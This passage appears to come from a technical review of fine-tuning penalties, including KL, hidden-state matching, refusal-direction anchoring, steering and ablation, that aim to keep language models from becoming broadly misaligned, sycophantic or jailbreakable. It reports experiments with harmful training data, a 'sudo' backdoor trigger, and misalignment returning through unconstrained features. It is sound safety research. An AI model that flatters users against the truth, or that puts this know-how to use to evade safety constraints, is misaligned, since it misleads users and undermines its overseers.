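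The penalty can also look effective just because it slows training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) followed models through 40 training steps on insecure code and found that, on average, 93% of the learning came before any misalignment appeared. Stopping early avoided 71% of the misalignment cases while keeping at least 90% of the task performance, so a penalty is worth having only if it does better than early stopping.

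### LDIFS and KL on the same harmful data

Kaczér and colleagues ran the main comparison, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for one epoch on each of four datasets of subtly harmful answers: insecure code, and bad advice on law, medicine and security. Some runs added LDIFS, which compared hidden states at every fifth layer and every token, while others added a KL penalty. Both penalties were computed on the harmful training examples.

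Each model then answered 24 open-ended general questions and 30 held-out questions from its training domain. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers from 0 to 100. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers. The in-domain columns show how well the model learned the behavior in its training data.

| Training data | General: no penalty | General: LDIFS | General: KL | In-domain: no penalty | In-domain: LDIFS | In-domain: KL |
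|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.01 | 3.64 | 0.38 | 51.60 | 52.98 | 25.69 |
| Legal | 25.29 | 26.75 | 2.21 | 22.73 | 22.03 | 8.73 |
| Medical | 19.75 | 20.21 | 1.58 | 51.73 | 51.27 | 35.77 |
| Security | 26.25 | 24.42 | 2.04 | 16.83 | 17.70 | 6.57 |

Before fine-tuning, the model gave misaligned answers to 0.08% of the general questions. LDIFS made no real difference. It did slightly better than plain training on two datasets and slightly worse on the other two, and each figure comes from a single run. The KL penalty cut general misalignment by more than 90% on every dataset. It also made answers more coherent, so the drop isn't due to the coherence threshold excluding more harmful but incoherent answers.

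The KL penalty also cut in-domain learning by about half, but on the code data it did more than stop the model's learning early. With a weaker penalty ($\lambda$ = 0.03), general misalignment was only 0.54%, while in-domain misalignment was 50.23%, nearly as high as without a penalty. The advice datasets did not show this combination of low general and high in-domain misalignment. At the same weight, the model trained on legal advice still gave misaligned answers to 18.38% of the general questions.

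KL also blocked some harmless learning. Kaczér and colleagues trained the model on arithmetic with redefined operators, where 4 + 2 might mean 4 × 2. At three levels of difficulty, plain fine-tuning reached 30.0%, 34.3% and 37.7% accuracy. LDIFS reached 29.4%, 34.9% and 37.7%, and KL reached 0%, 1% and 0%. The reference model assigns nearly all its probability to 6 as the answer to 4 + 2, so the divergence is largest on the tokens that have to change.

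The KL penalty did not hurt performance on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese. Models trained with KL scored 44.6%, compared with 41.6% for plain fine-tuning and 39.5% for LDIFS. But in a reinforcement-learning experiment on school maths, accuracy fell from 90.7% without KL to 87.7% at a KL weight of 0.1 and 61.3% at a weight of 1, below the untuned model's 66.3%.

### Why did LDIFS do nothing?

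Kaczér and colleagues tried five weights for each penalty. These are the results for medical advice, again as percentages of misaligned answers:

| $\lambda$ | KL: general | KL: in-domain | LDIFS: general | LDIFS: in-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15.38 | 53.43 | 21.17 | 52.43 |
| 0.03 | 10.25 | 52.53 | 21.29 | 52.30 |
| 0.1 | 1.58 | 35.77 | 21.67 | 53.27 |
| 0.3 | 0.00 | 6.60 | 20.42 | 51.33 |
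| 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 20.21 | 51.27 |

Making LDIFS a hundred times stronger changed almost nothing, most likely because the penalty was too weak to affect training even at the highest weight. This explanation is an inference, because the paper does not report how far the hidden states moved with or without the penalty. But any penalty that held the hidden states in place should interfere with learning at some point, as KL does. The arithmetic results also fit this explanation. Kaczér and colleagues credit LDIFS with letting the model learn new tasks, but having no penalty would allow that equally well.

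The loss formula in the paper makes the flat results more puzzling. It sums squared differences over all the selected layers and tokens. If hidden states of length 100 shift by 5%, each contributes 25, so an example with 200 tokens and five matched layers contributes 25,000. Even at $\lambda$ = 0.01, the penalty would be 250, against a task loss of around 1, and the model could hardly have learned anything. If the code instead averages over layers, tokens and the 3,584 numbers in each hidden state, the penalty is about 0.007, negligible even at $\lambda$ = 1. So the code probably averages, or else a bug kept the penalty from affecting the model's weights. The original LDIFS used a penalty weight of 10 on rescaled vectors, which is outside the range that Kaczér and colleagues tested.

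Two other explanations are plausible. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, and matching every fifth layer from the start would leave the last few unmatched, so the model could have learned its harmful answers there. The harmful anchors may also have contributed. On these examples, the task loss encourages the same change that the penalty discourages, whereas with separate anchors a model may be able to keep both low.

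The KL penalty used the same harmful examples and still worked, so bad anchors cannot be the only explanation. But they can stop a hidden-state penalty from preventing misalignment even when it does affect training. This happened to Alssum and colleagues' penalty when a fifth of the maths data was harmful.

For these reasons, the LDIFS result is weak evidence against feature matching. A useful replication would raise the weight until in-domain learning starts to get worse, report the hidden-state distance at each weight, and try anchors from outside the harmful dataset.

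### Refusals and the last layer

Lu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 500 harmful examples with a penalty on hidden-state changes at every layer. Between steps 120 and 480, the hidden states' average distance from the reference stayed at about 35, less than after ordinary training on film reviews with no penalty. Over the same steps, the share of harmful answers rose from 12% to 59%. They conclude that limiting overall drift is not enough for safety.

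The result is evidence against treating a small average distance as a sign that a model is still safe. It is weaker evidence about feature matching itself, because Lu and colleagues used a single fixed penalty weight of 0.5 and do not report how large a distance of 35 is relative to the norm of the hidden states. Hidden states can also keep changing direction while their distance from the frozen model's states stays constant, and an average over layers can hide a large change near the output.

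Their own method, Safety Bottleneck Regularization, matches much less. It takes eight dangerous requests, such as a question about making a bomb, and records the reference model's last-layer hidden state at the end of each prompt. During fine-tuning, it penalises the squared distance to those eight vectors. Lu and colleagues tested it on four tasks, with harmful examples making up 10% of the training data. Averaged over the tasks, the results were:

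| Method | Harmful answers (%) | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 70.7 | 78.1 |
| Constraint on the answer's first tokens (DeepAlign) | 25.1 | 76.0 |
| Safety Bottleneck Regularization | 5.7 | 78.2 |

This is the strongest result for any hidden-state penalty on refusals. It held up on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-1.1-7B, and a single anchor reduced harmful answers from 67.8% to about 6%. But it supports output anchoring almost as much as feature matching, because matching the final hidden state at the end of the prompt is close to matching how the reply begins. DeepAlign also constrains the start of the answer, but without the separate set of dangerous requests, so the table doesn't show whether hidden states or better anchors caused the improvement.

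The penalty was far less effective at earlier layers. The rate of harmful answers was 76.8% when Lu and colleagues matched layer 2 of 32, and 55.9% when they matched layer 30. It fell to 5.8% only when they matched layer 32, which has no unmatched layers above it. They matched one layer at a time, so the experiment doesn't show whether matching earlier layers as well as the last one would help.

The method also reduced harmful answers prompted by a hidden trigger. In another run, half of the harmful questions in the training data ended in the word "sudo" and came with harmful answers, while the other half came with refusals. After plain fine-tuning, the model gave harmful answers to 65.7% of test questions with the trigger. With the penalty, it did so for 4.7%, even though none of the candidate anchors contained the trigger. This is encouraging, but a finite anchor set doesn't guarantee it,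 and one short word at the end of a recognisable request is an easy case.

Lu and colleagues explain the success of a single anchor by showing that other malicious questions have final hidden states close to it, at an average distance of 2.5, compared with 6.8 for harmless prompts. But the harmless prompts came from a film-review classification task, so part of the gap may reflect the form of the prompt rather than its danger. A fairer comparison would include harmless questions that sound dangerous, which would also test whether the model had become over-cautious. The model scored slightly higher on general instructions than it did after plain fine-tuning, so it had evidently not started refusing everything.

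Refusal is also unusually easy to protect this way because it normally shows in the first few words. A model that hides a failed test in the third paragraph of a sound-looking report may begin the report exactly as an honest model would.

### Matching on separate alignment data

In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) tested the version of feature matching closest to the remedy for an aligned model. They penalised the mean squared distance between the hidden states of the trained and frozen models at every layer, using a small alignment dataset separate from the new task's data. They compared feature matching with six other methods, including a KL penalty on the same alignment data and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers. For most methods, they varied the strength and plotted the trade-off between learning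 the task and staying aligned, so those results did not depend on a single choice of strength.

In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B was trained on harmful medical advice, with about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation as the alignment data. The aim was a model that gives bad medical advice but behaves well elsewhere. KL and DPO gave the best trade-offs between these goals, ahead of hidden-state matching. Simply mixing the alignment examples into the training data slightly reduced general alignment.

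Mixing plausibly failed because it trained the model to imitate mediocre text. The example answers came from another source, and some were good only by comparison with a worse alternative. A KL penalty uses the same text only to compare two models, so the quality of the answers matters less. Feature matching shares that advantage but still did worse than KL. Raw, unscaled distances may have put it at a disadvantage, but this is the best available comparison on emergent misalignment, and it favours matching outputs over matching hidden states.

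The second experiment concerned sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Azarbal and colleagues fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, the user proposed a correct answer and asked the model to confirm it. The user never proposed a wrong answer. The model got better at maths but also began confirming false claims about maths, capital cities and medicine, even on questions it answered correctly when asked directly.

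As alignment data, the team used conversations in which the assistant corrects a user's mistake about a capital city. Both KL and hidden-state matching looked promising. Gradient projection, which removes the part of each training step that would affect the loss on the alignment data, had the best result. However, the confidence intervals over six training runs were wide, even for plain fine-tuning, so the experiment does not establish a ranking of the three methods. It is still the most relevant success so far for hidden-state matching, on a disposition that the training data damaged by accident.

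The protection depended heavily on the subject of the corrections. Only corrections about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy on questions about that subject. If the same holds for the hospital model, anchors in which it admits ignorance about geography may do little to keep it honest about drug doses.

A smaller experiment by the same team shows how this can happen. They taught Gemma a rule that turned a point and a trigger word into a colour, with the words drawn from categories such as foods, animals and emotions. They then changed the colours only for words about positive emotions. Accuracy on all other categories fell from 100% to zero. Adding examples with one food word restored the right colours for that word but hardly helped with other foods. With five words from one category, accuracy began to recover in other categories too.

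Words for negative emotions, which were closest in meaning to the retrained category, were the hardest to recover. This fits what Kaplan and colleagues found with facts. The colour experiment replayed old examples and did not use a hidden-state penalty, but there is no obvious reason why matching hidden states would avoid the problem.

### Matching across two versions of a prompt

A related method uses hidden states to strengthen a disposition. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, start from pairs of prompts. The clean prompt asks a question, and the wrapped prompt adds something that should not matter, such as the user's preferred wrong answer or a role-play story around a dangerous request. Their activation consistency training minimises

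$$D_{\text{ACT}} = \Big\langle \big\lVert h_{\ell,t}(x_{\text{wrapped}};\theta) - h_{\ell,t}(x_{\text{clean}};\theta_0) \big\rVert_2^2 \Big\rangle_{\ell,t} ,$$

averaged over all layers and the tokens that both prompts share at the end. This is feature matching with a frozen reference, except that the two models read different prompts.

Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues tested what a perfect match would achieve. They ran Gemma 2 2B on a wrapped prompt and overwrote its hidden states with those from the clean prompt. Overwriting every layer at every prompt token raised the rate at which the model avoided sycophancy from 49% to 86%. Overwriting layer 20 alone raised it only to 65%. The full replacement is close to deleting the user's hint, so its success is not very surprising, but the gap between the two results supports matching several layers.

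They then compared training on hidden states with training on outputs, in which the model learns to answer the wrapped prompt as it answered the clean one. Across four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two methods did about equally well on sycophancy, though hidden-state training tended to reduce it slightly more and output training improved MMLU accuracy more. Output training was better against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals.

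Part of that difference may come from the choice of tokens. Matching every position made training unstable, so the team matched only the shared ending. This leaves few tokens to match when a jailbreak adds its text at the end, though the hidden-state method still reduced such jailbreaks.

The weight of 0.0001 in these experiments is much smaller than the weights Kaczér and colleagues used for LDIFS. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses the same factor to avoid numerical overflow, because hidden-state values can reach 100 to 300 or more. But these weights are poor evidence of how strong a penalty must be to stop harmful data from misaligning a model, because consistency training has no competing task loss and Adam-type optimisers largely cancel out the overall scale of a loss.

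If the clean answer is faulty, the method trains the model toward a faulty target, much as matching a frozen aligned model preserves that model's flaws. According to *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), Africa and Mani found that consistency training can worsen a model's existing misalignment.

### What happens when the penalty ends?

A developer who protects a model during one round of fine-tuning may not control the next. Soligo, Turner and colleagues studied this problem in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (ICLR 2026). According to Kaczér and colleagues, training with a KL penalty produced a narrowly misaligned model, which gave harmful answers in the training domain but behaved normally elsewhere. This model fitted the training data less well than a broadly misaligned one, and a little more training without the penalty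 brought the broad misalignment back.

Write $\mathcal{L}$ for the task loss of each solution and $D$ for its distance from the reference. The penalised model settles on the narrow solution because

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{narrow}} + \lambda D_{\text{narrow}} \;<\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{broad}} + \lambda D_{\text{broad}}, \qquad\text{although}\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{broad}} < \mathcal{L}_{\text{narrow}} .$$

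Without the penalty, only the second inequality remains, and training favours the broad solution. Replacing KL with feature matching changes $D$ but not the two task losses, so training without the penalty would still favour the broad solution. At best, feature matching could leave the model in a state from which training takes longer to reach that solution.

Researchers could measure that directly. They would train one model with KL and another with feature matching until both had learned the narrow task equally well and behaved equally well elsewhere. They would then drop the penalties, continue training on the same harmful data and count the steps until general misalignment returned. As a baseline, they would train the original aligned model on that data without a penalty.

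If the KL model became misaligned much sooner than the feature-matched one, it would suggest that internal changes had built up in the KL model while its answers stayed good, and that matching hidden states had prevented them. If both became misaligned equally soon, matching hidden states would have added no lasting protection. If both became misaligned sooner than the baseline, neither penalty would have kept the model as robust as it was before, however well it behaved while the penalty was applied.

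Keeping a constraint in place may not be enough either. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) restricts a small set of internal features and cuts emergent misalignment by up to 95%, but misalignment returns under prolonged training, apparently through other features or layers.

Another approach tries to make the model's disposition more robust before the risky training begins. Nam, Kim and Jeong (2025), in *Learning from the Undesirable*, copy the model at each training step and worsen the copy with one update that raises the task loss. They then penalise the distance between the copy's hidden states and the current model's, so that the model learns to keep its hidden states stable under a bad update.

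This penalty has no frozen reference, so its target changes as the model changes. If the model slowly becomes less honest, the penalty does not counteract that.

The method did slow deliberate attempts to undo safety training. Nam and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on safe answers, either normally or with their penalty, and then fine-tuned both versions on harmful answers without any protection. The success rate of harmful requests was up to 45% lower for the version trained with the penalty. However, this attack lasted only a few steps, whereas the models that Lu and colleagues protected went through 20 epochs with harmful data. Nam and colleagues also fine-tuned the already aligned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on school maths. Its average score on two tests of toxicity and truthfulness fell from 69.9 to 67.6 with plain training and to 69.0 with the penalty.

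## Is it enough to hold only the directions linked to a trait?

Full feature matching resists every change in the hidden states, although most of the change may have little to do with the disposition at risk. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) measured how little. They trained LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, which caused some emergent misalignment, or on secure code, which did not. They averaged the change in hidden states over a fixed set of prompts and compared it with a "persona" direction, which points from the hidden states of aligned answers to those of misaligned ones.

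The cosine between the average drift and this direction was 0.11 to 0.15 after training on insecure code and about zero after training on secure code. The squared cosine is the share of the squared drift that lies along the direction, so even after insecure code that share was only 1% to 2%. With either kind of code, more than half of the squared drift in the chat models pointed back towards the model as it was before alignment training. A penalty on the full distance would therefore mostly resist drift that both kinds of training produce. That shared drift could still weaken other dispositions, such as refusal, which this comparison did not cover.

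If a trait lies along a few known directions, a developer can match only those directions to the frozen model and let the rest of the hidden state change during training.

### Finding a direction and holding it

The usual way to find a direction is to subtract one average hidden state from another. For refusal, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, run harmful and harmless instructions through the aligned model and record the hidden state at the last token of each. At layer $\ell$, the difference in means is

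$$d_\ell = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{H}} h_\ell^0(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{B}} h_\ell^0(x), \qquad r_\ell = \frac{d_\ell}{\lVert d_\ell\rVert},$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ and $\mathcal{B}$ are the harmful and harmless sets. Arditi and colleagues had shown in 2024 that adding this direction to the hidden states makes a model refuse, and that removing it makes the model comply.

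To hold the direction, training penalises the squared projection of the hidden-state change onto it:

$$D_{\text{dir}} = (r^\top \Delta)^2 .$$

For several directions, written as perpendicular unit vectors in the columns of a matrix $V$, the penalty becomes $\lVert V^\top\Delta\rVert^2$. This is an importance-matrix penalty with $M = VV^\top$, except that the directions come from a contrast between behaviours rather than from a loss.

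Suppose that harmful requests have an average hidden state of (3, 4, 1) and harmless ones (0, 0, 1). The difference is (3, 4, 0), so $r$ is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Three possible changes then cost:

| Change $\Delta$ | Squared projection | Full squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 1.6, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, −3, 12) | 0 | 169 |
| (0, 0, 2) | 0 | 4 |

The change (1.2, 1.6, 0) lies along the refusal direction, and both penalties discourage it. If the hospital model needs the change (4, −3, 12) to learn new procedures, the projection penalty for it is zero, whereas the full-distance penalty is about 42 times as large as for the change to refusal. The projection penalty is also zero for the change (0, 0, 2), which does damage if later layers also use the third number to decide whether to refuse.

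Du and colleagues penalise the absolute change in the projection, rather than its square, at every layer and every answer token in the training data. They fine-tuned three chat models for ten epochs on 6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 Alpaca dialogues. In the table, "attacks" is the average success rate, in per cent, across six sets of harmful requests, four of which are jailbreaks. "Task" is accuracy on new reasoning problems.

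| Training | Llama-2-7B: attacks | Llama-2-7B: task | Llama-3-8B: attacks | Llama-3-8B: task | Qwen2-7B: attacks | Qwen2-7B: task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 41.6 | 5.7 | 73.6 | 18.9 | 63.4 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 61.2 | 66.0 | 71.3 | 76.6 | 69.1 | 75.0 |
| Light constraint throughout | 28.8 | 66.2 | 62.7 | 76.4 | 36.3 | 74.8 |
| Strong constraint, then none | 20.5 | 66.4 | 37.9 | 77.0 | 33.5 | 75.6 |
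| Strong constraint, then none, plus 1,000 safety examples | 12.9 | 67.0 | 9.2 | 76.2 | 17.6 | 76.0 |

The constraint barely reduced performance on the new task, but it protected Llama-3 poorly until the safety examples were added to the training data. On Llama-2, those examples cut attack success to 35.3% without any constraint and to 17.0% with the light one. Du and colleagues tested the examples without a constraint only on Llama-2, so it is unclear how much the constraint contributed to the best results for the other two models.

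The refusal direction moved fastest in the first epoch, so Du and colleagues applied a strong constraint at the start (about four epochs for the Llama models and sixteen for Qwen2) and then trained normally for ten epochs. This worked better than a light constraint throughout. The extra epochs don't explain the improvement, because plain fine-tuning for the same total length made the models less safe. When the team added 100 harmful examples to Llama-2's training data, attack success was 39.8% with the early constraint and 67.1% without it. So the protection can last after the constraint is removed, at least for refusals and mostly harmless data. Keeping the strong constraint on throughout made the models safer still but reduced what they learned, even though it held only one direction per layer.

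Constraining all layers worked better than constraining only the last layer on all three models. On Llama-2, attacks succeeded 28.8% of the time with all layers constrained and 48.3% with only the last. Some of that gap may come from the heavier total penalty, as with LDIFS. Du and colleagues did not try a random direction or full feature matching, so we can't tell from their results how much of the benefit depends on choosing the refusal direction.

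The penalty holds the projection onto the old direction, which is weaker than holding the direction itself. Suppose training adds a vector $p$, at right angles to $r$, to the hidden states of harmful requests only. The difference in means becomes $d + p$, and its cosine with the old direction is

$$\frac{\lVert d\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert d\rVert^2+\lVert p\rVert^2}} .$$

If $p$ is as long as $d$, the direction has turned by 45 degrees and the penalty is still zero. In Du and colleagues' runs, however, the direction turned less with the penalty than without it, so holding one projection apparently limited other drift too. *RefusalGuard* (2026) tries to preserve more of the structure around refusal and reports attack success close to that of the original aligned models. Fine-tuning can also change the layer and token position where the refusal direction appears, according to *Restoring General and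 Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026). This is another reason to constrain more than one layer.

### Blocking the features that cause misalignment

*BLOCK-EM* chooses its directions by testing how they affect the model's behavior. The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad financial advice until it became misaligned. Using a sparse autoencoder at layer 20 of 32, they looked for the features whose activity had changed most. They steered the original model along each candidate feature's direction to see whether this caused misalignment, and steered the misaligned model the opposite way to see whether this repaired it. They kept 20 of about 131,000 features.

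They then restarted from the original model with a penalty that works in one direction only. If $K^+$ holds the features that rise with misalignment and $K^-$ those that fall, the penalty on each answer token is

$$D_{\text{block}} = \sum_{k\in K^+}\max(f_k-f_k^0,\,0)^2 + \sum_{k\in K^-}\max(f_k^0-f_k,\,0)^2 .$$

The values $f_k^0$ come from the frozen original model run on the same text, so this is feature matching on a few features. A change away from misalignment adds no penalty.

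Plain fine-tuning on the financial data made 40% of answers to general questions misaligned. The penalty reduced this to 21% at a moderate strength and 2.8% at a very high one. At the very high strength, 12% of answers were incoherent. Penalizing the same 20 features also worked for other training data. Averaged over six domains, including health advice and vulnerable code, one setting cut misalignment by 93%, while success at the narrow task fell by only 4% in relative terms. Penalizing 20 random features had no effect, and penalizing the 20 whose activity had changed most, chosen without the causal tests, reduced misalignment only partially.

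At similar levels of narrow learning, output anchoring with KL and preventive steering both removed less misalignment than the feature penalty. This is the best result so far for a hidden-state penalty against KL on emergent misalignment. Azarbal and colleagues had found that KL did better than full matching. The comparison isn't quite even, because only the feature penalty uses a model that has already become misaligned. The KL penalty also used the harmful training examples as its anchors, and separate alignment prompts might have worked better.

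### Holding features during preference training

The same idea can limit drift while a model is still learning people's preferences. TDPO, a variant of DPO, adds a KL penalty at every token. For the Gemma models, the scores for 1,024 tokens come to about 262 million numbers. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2024), in *Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders*, replace this comparison with one between a few SAE features, in a method called FPO:

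$$D_{\text{FPO}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in I_k}\big(\bar f_i-\bar f_i^{\,0}\big)^2 .$$

Here $\bar f_i$ is the activity of feature $i$ pooled over the tokens of an answer, and $I_k$ contains the most active features in either model. As in GeRe, training can use stored reference values.

FPO roughly matched the performance of token-level KL. With Gemma-2-2B, it ranked the preferred answer higher in 64.1% of pairs, compared with 64.2% for the stronger version of TDPO, and used about 17% less memory. On a set of hard technical questions, it won 50.6% of direct comparisons with that version of TDPO at 2 billion parameters and 49.5% at 9 billion.

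Constraining a few features can evidently determine whether a disposition develops. In another experiment, Yin and colleagues applied the constraint only to chosen features. Attacks on the trained model succeeded 30% of the time without the constraint, 5% when it was applied to features related to harm, and 80% when it was applied to features related to safety. The reference model had learned to hold conversations but had not yet had preference training, so holding the safety features in place probably stopped the trained model from strengthening them.

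### Steering and ablation

Preventive steering adds a persona vector to the model's hidden states during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards, without comparing the model with a reference. Chen and colleagues introduced both the method and persona vectors in 2025. A persona vector is a difference in means for a character trait. Kaczér and colleagues, for example, computed an "evil" vector by averaging hidden states over answers written under an "evil" system prompt and subtracting the average under a "helpful" one.

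Steering a model toward an unwanted trait during training can reduce how much of that trait the weights learn. Suppose fitting the new data requires a shift of 5 along the trait's vector. Without steering, the weights learn to produce all 5. If steering supplies 3, the weights need to learn only 2, and only that shift of 2 remains when the steering stops.

By the same arithmetic, subtracting 3 during training would make the weights learn 8. Drake and Eberstadt saw this effect when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice. Steering it away from the persona direction during training raised misalignment from 24.2% to 49.7%, averaged over three runs, while steering with random directions of the same size gave rates of 15.5% to 19.4%. A matching penalty avoids this problem because it acts on what the weights produce.

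Steering can also affect traits it doesn't target. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three chat models on data that made them hallucinate or flatter the user. With the strongest steering, hallucination scores were still 70% or more on every model, and sycophancy scores ranged from 28% to 76%. But steering against hallucination cut the success rate of harmful requests from 61% to 22% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 72% to 4% on Qwen2.5-7B.

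That side effect was welcome. With sycophancy, the changes were smaller and the safety tests gave different results. On Qwen2.5-14B, compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59% on one test and did not change on another. MMLU scores barely changed in any of these series, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed the changes. Each figure comes from a single run, but the persona vectors for these traits do not seem to be separate from refusal.

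Ablation deletes the chosen directions from the hidden states during training. If the columns of $V$ span them, the network continues from

$$\tilde h = (I - VV^\top)\,h .$$

The part of $h$ along $V$ no longer affects the loss, so strengthening it doesn't help the model fit the training data. But if that part changes as a side effect, ablation doesn't pull it back as a reference would. Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025, which finds such directions with interpretability tools and switches the ablation off after training. According to Drake and Eberstadt, CAFT reduced emergent misalignment from training on insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and about sixfold in a Mistral model.

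Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found the directions before any harmful training. The study ran the aligned Qwen2.5-14B model on identical answers twice, once after a system prompt describing a reckless speaker and once after one describing a careful speaker, and derived a small set of directions from the differences in hidden states. Ablating them throughout training on bad advice cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while ablating the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. The model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give. That is no loss for a developer who never wanted the advice, but it means the ablation did not separate the narrow behavior being trained from the broader misalignment.

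It mattered that the intervention acted on the hidden states and did so during training. When Nadaf instead blocked weight updates along the same directions, misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the block, although these runs trained fewer of the model's matrices. Ablating the directions only after training removed about a third of the misalignment.

### Can a trait move to other directions?

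*BLOCK-EM* gives the clearest evidence that training can produce a trait even when the directions linked to it are held. With a moderately strong penalty, the model was misaligned on about 32% of general questions after two epochs, although the penalty stayed close to zero. Twenty features can constrain at most 20 of the layer's 4,096 dimensions, so training could still produce the behaviour through the others.

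The researchers investigated how misalignment returned. It still returned when they froze every layer above 20, so later layers were not essential. They then replaced the misaligned model's layer-20 hidden state with the original model's at each generated token. Misalignment disappeared and the answers stayed coherent, so the cause lay in parts of that hidden state that the 20 features did not cover. A new search found other features at the same layer that could steer the behaviour about 60% as strongly as the first set. Penalising a combined set of 100 features kept misalignment lower throughout longer training.

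Refusal also seems to depend on more than one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports several directions in Gemma 2 2B that each affect refusal and barely influence one another. A penalty on the difference-in-means direction covers only one of them. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) presents a quicker way to find several refusal directions at once.

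It is less clear whether directions found with one kind of bad data protect against another. The features from financial advice worked in all six domains, and Nadaf found that the directions for four domains had an average overlap of 0.51, compared with 0.0008 for random directions. Drake and Eberstadt found much less overlap between their directions for code, medical, financial and sports advice, which had cosines of 0.03 to 0.27 with one another, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 between repeated runs on the same code data. Removing the code direction did not help the model trained on medical advice. Part of the disagreement comes from how overlap was measured. Drake and Eberstadt rescaled the hidden states so that naturally variable directions would not dominate, and without that step the cosine between finance and sports was 0.57 instead of 0.04.

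The developer must also know which trait to protect. Refusal directions and persona vectors need only contrasting prompts, so a developer can compute them from the aligned model before fine-tuning starts. But Azarbal and colleagues' model became sycophantic from being trained to find greatest common divisors, and a developer probably wouldn't think to compute a sycophancy vector before that kind of training.

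### When to match the whole state

Full matching is better when the trait at risk is unknown or has no reliable direction, and when training will last long enough for the behaviour to emerge through directions that a selective penalty doesn't cover. In the *BLOCK-EM* experiment, restoring the whole layer-20 state removed misalignment that the 20-feature penalty had missed. A full-distance penalty could have penalized those changes during training, but it would also have hindered learning of the narrow task.

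The loss of plasticity depends on which texts the developer applies the full match to. The hidden states have to change on the hospital's training texts, so it makes sense to hold only the directions linked to refusal and honesty there. The model should behave as before on separate prompts that call for a refusal or an admission of ignorance, so a full match on those prompts should interfere less with the new learning. None of these experiments tests the two together.

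A developer could also add a small weight $\varepsilon$ on the full distance, as elastic feature consolidation does:

$$D = (r^\top\Delta)^2 + \varepsilon\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 .$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the penalties for the three changes in the earlier table are 4.04, 1.69 and 0.04. The penalty for the large useful change is now low enough to allow it, but the small harmful change at right angles to $r$ still has almost no penalty. Raising $\varepsilon$ to 0.5 would raise the penalty to 2 for the harmful change and 84.5 for the useful one. No value of $\varepsilon$ can make the harmful change's penalty the larger of the two, because all directions outside $r$ are weighted equally. Penalizing the harmful change more would require finding the missing direction.
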